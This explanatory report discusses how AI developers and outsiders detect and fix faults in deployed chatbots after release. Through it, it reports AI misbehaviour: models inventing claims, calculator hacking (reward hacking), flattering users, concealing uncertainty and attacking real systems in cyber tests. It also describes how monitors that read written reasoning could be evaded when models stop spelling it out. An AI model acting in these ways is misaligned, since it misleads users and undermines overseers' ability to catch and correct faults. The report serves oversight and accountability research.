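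The figures aren't directly comparable with October's because they cover the slower "Thinking" versions of the models, the graders were different, and users' conversations may have differed too. They therefore don't prove that the October correction wore off, but they show that a fault can become more than twice as common from one model to the next even though the developer has defined it, tests for it and tries to forecast it.

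OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses danger that builds up gradually. It introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases where the user might harm someone else.

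These are test results, so they don't yet show a closed loop. Such percentages also depend heavily on the choice of test. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In May it reported a 50% improvement in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which would be impossible on a test where the model already scored 95%.

In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. A company that chose its changes by user approval would have had no reason to adopt the summaries. They cover only self-harm and harm to others for now, so someone with delusions like Allan Brooks's might not benefit.

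### Counting what people ask Claude

Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, lets Anthropic study how people use Claude without having staff read individual chats. The tool groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a label for each group. Staff then see the labels and the totals.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%. That is at most five conversations, so chance alone could have halved or doubled the figure, but it is still good evidence that such requests are rare.

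This kind of analysis shows what people ask for better than it shows whether the answers were good. A letter with an invented forklift licence would probably be grouped with thousands of accurate letters under a label something like "help with job applications". To find it, someone would have to use the tool to look specifically for false claims.

Anthropic says in *Societal Impacts* that it uses such findings to change Claude's behaviour, write new tests and improve its products. This describes a feedback loop in general terms, but it isn't evidence that any particular loop closed.

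### When the model stops writing down its reasoning

Many monitors rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's graders, for example, count a claim as invented only if the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't true. If a later model still invented facts but its written reasoning no longer indicated this, the measured rate would fall while the misbehaviour continued.

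Developers are already worried about this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Some monitors that Anthropic runs in production are now built on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

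The same tools may help with diagnosis, where many feedback loops stall. A transcript shows what a model did, but engineers also need to know why before they can choose a fix. Anthropic has used interpretability to investigate why its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Could an outsider run the same checks?

So far, the developers have done all the measuring. Outsiders rarely have access to production traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations. They had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production traffic.

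WildChat did better than its age would suggest. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, about two-thirds of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Even so, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the replays reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better on a given fault were right 63.9% of the time, which is useful but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

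Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although estimates of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse. WildChat's more serious weakness is with agents. Errors for the six kinds of fault most closely tied to tools and long tasks were about 37 times as large as for the others.

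Sheahan and Carroll could tell where WildChat worked and where it failed only because they had OpenAI's private data to compare it with. As people's use of assistants changes, outsiders could not tell whether WildChat still worked as a substitute for that data unless developers kept repeating the comparison and publishing the results.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 15 models from four developers 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the test with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out favouritism.

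### Asking the company to run the numbers

Alternatively, outsiders can write the questions and the developer can run them on its own data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial of this with three groups. The *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists them as a Stanford language technology lab, the Human Information Processing Lab (a psychology lab at Oxford), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study, Anthropic collected the data through Anthropic Insights, and the groups analysed the results independently.

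Webull reports that the researchers received totals and never saw the conversations. Anthropic carried out privacy and legal reviews, and Imperial College London audited the data sharing. These safeguards made the research slower and more expensive, but Anthropic has published the aggregate data and is considering an expansion.

This arrangement lets outsiders ask questions the company hadn't thought of, or hadn't wanted to ask. They still depend on the company to run the search correctly, and they can't open a conversation to see whether Claude's answer was wrong. The arrangement suits research on how people use an assistant better than an investigation of a suspected fault.

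### Pooling complaints from the public

People can describe a bad experience with an assistant without access to anyone's data. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which anyone affected can file a report, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. Those affected can include people who don't use the assistant, such as Jane Doe.

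Dai and colleagues compare two American schemes to show why pooling reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement that grew out of the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found worrying patterns in them. In the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, analysts look for side effects that people report unusually often, but nobody resolves individual cases. Reports to this system helped show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was a risk mainly for younger men.

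In April 2025, social media happened to expose flattery in a ChatGPT update. The flattery affected nearly everyone and made good jokes, so examples spread quickly on Twitter and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts brought no comparably quick response. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because people saw the accounts as individual tragedies rather than as a pattern, though they accept that the problem was also harder to fix. Faults that affect few people and aren't funny need a more deliberate way of collecting cases to reveal the pattern.

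Press coverage can inflate the number of reports, so a developer would still need to grade a random sample of conversations to find out how common a fault is.

It also matters who collects the reports. A developer can investigate them fully and fix the fault, but it can ignore them. An independent body can apply public pressure but can't change the product. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. A business that has bought the product is in between. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a hospital collects doctors' notes about an AI tool that writes up appointments, looks for patterns such as mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, and sends its findings to the supplier.

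### Assessors inside the company

Developers have recently started giving a few outsiders internal access. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have. The following month, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

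OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are too new to judge by results. They are promising for feedback loops mainly because an assessor might see what happens after a company finds a fault, which no public dataset can show. With access to the internal records, an assessor could pick 50 confirmed faults at random and follow each one from the first report to the repair. Whether anyone does so will depend on the scope the company agrees to and on whether its staff kept records of the faults.
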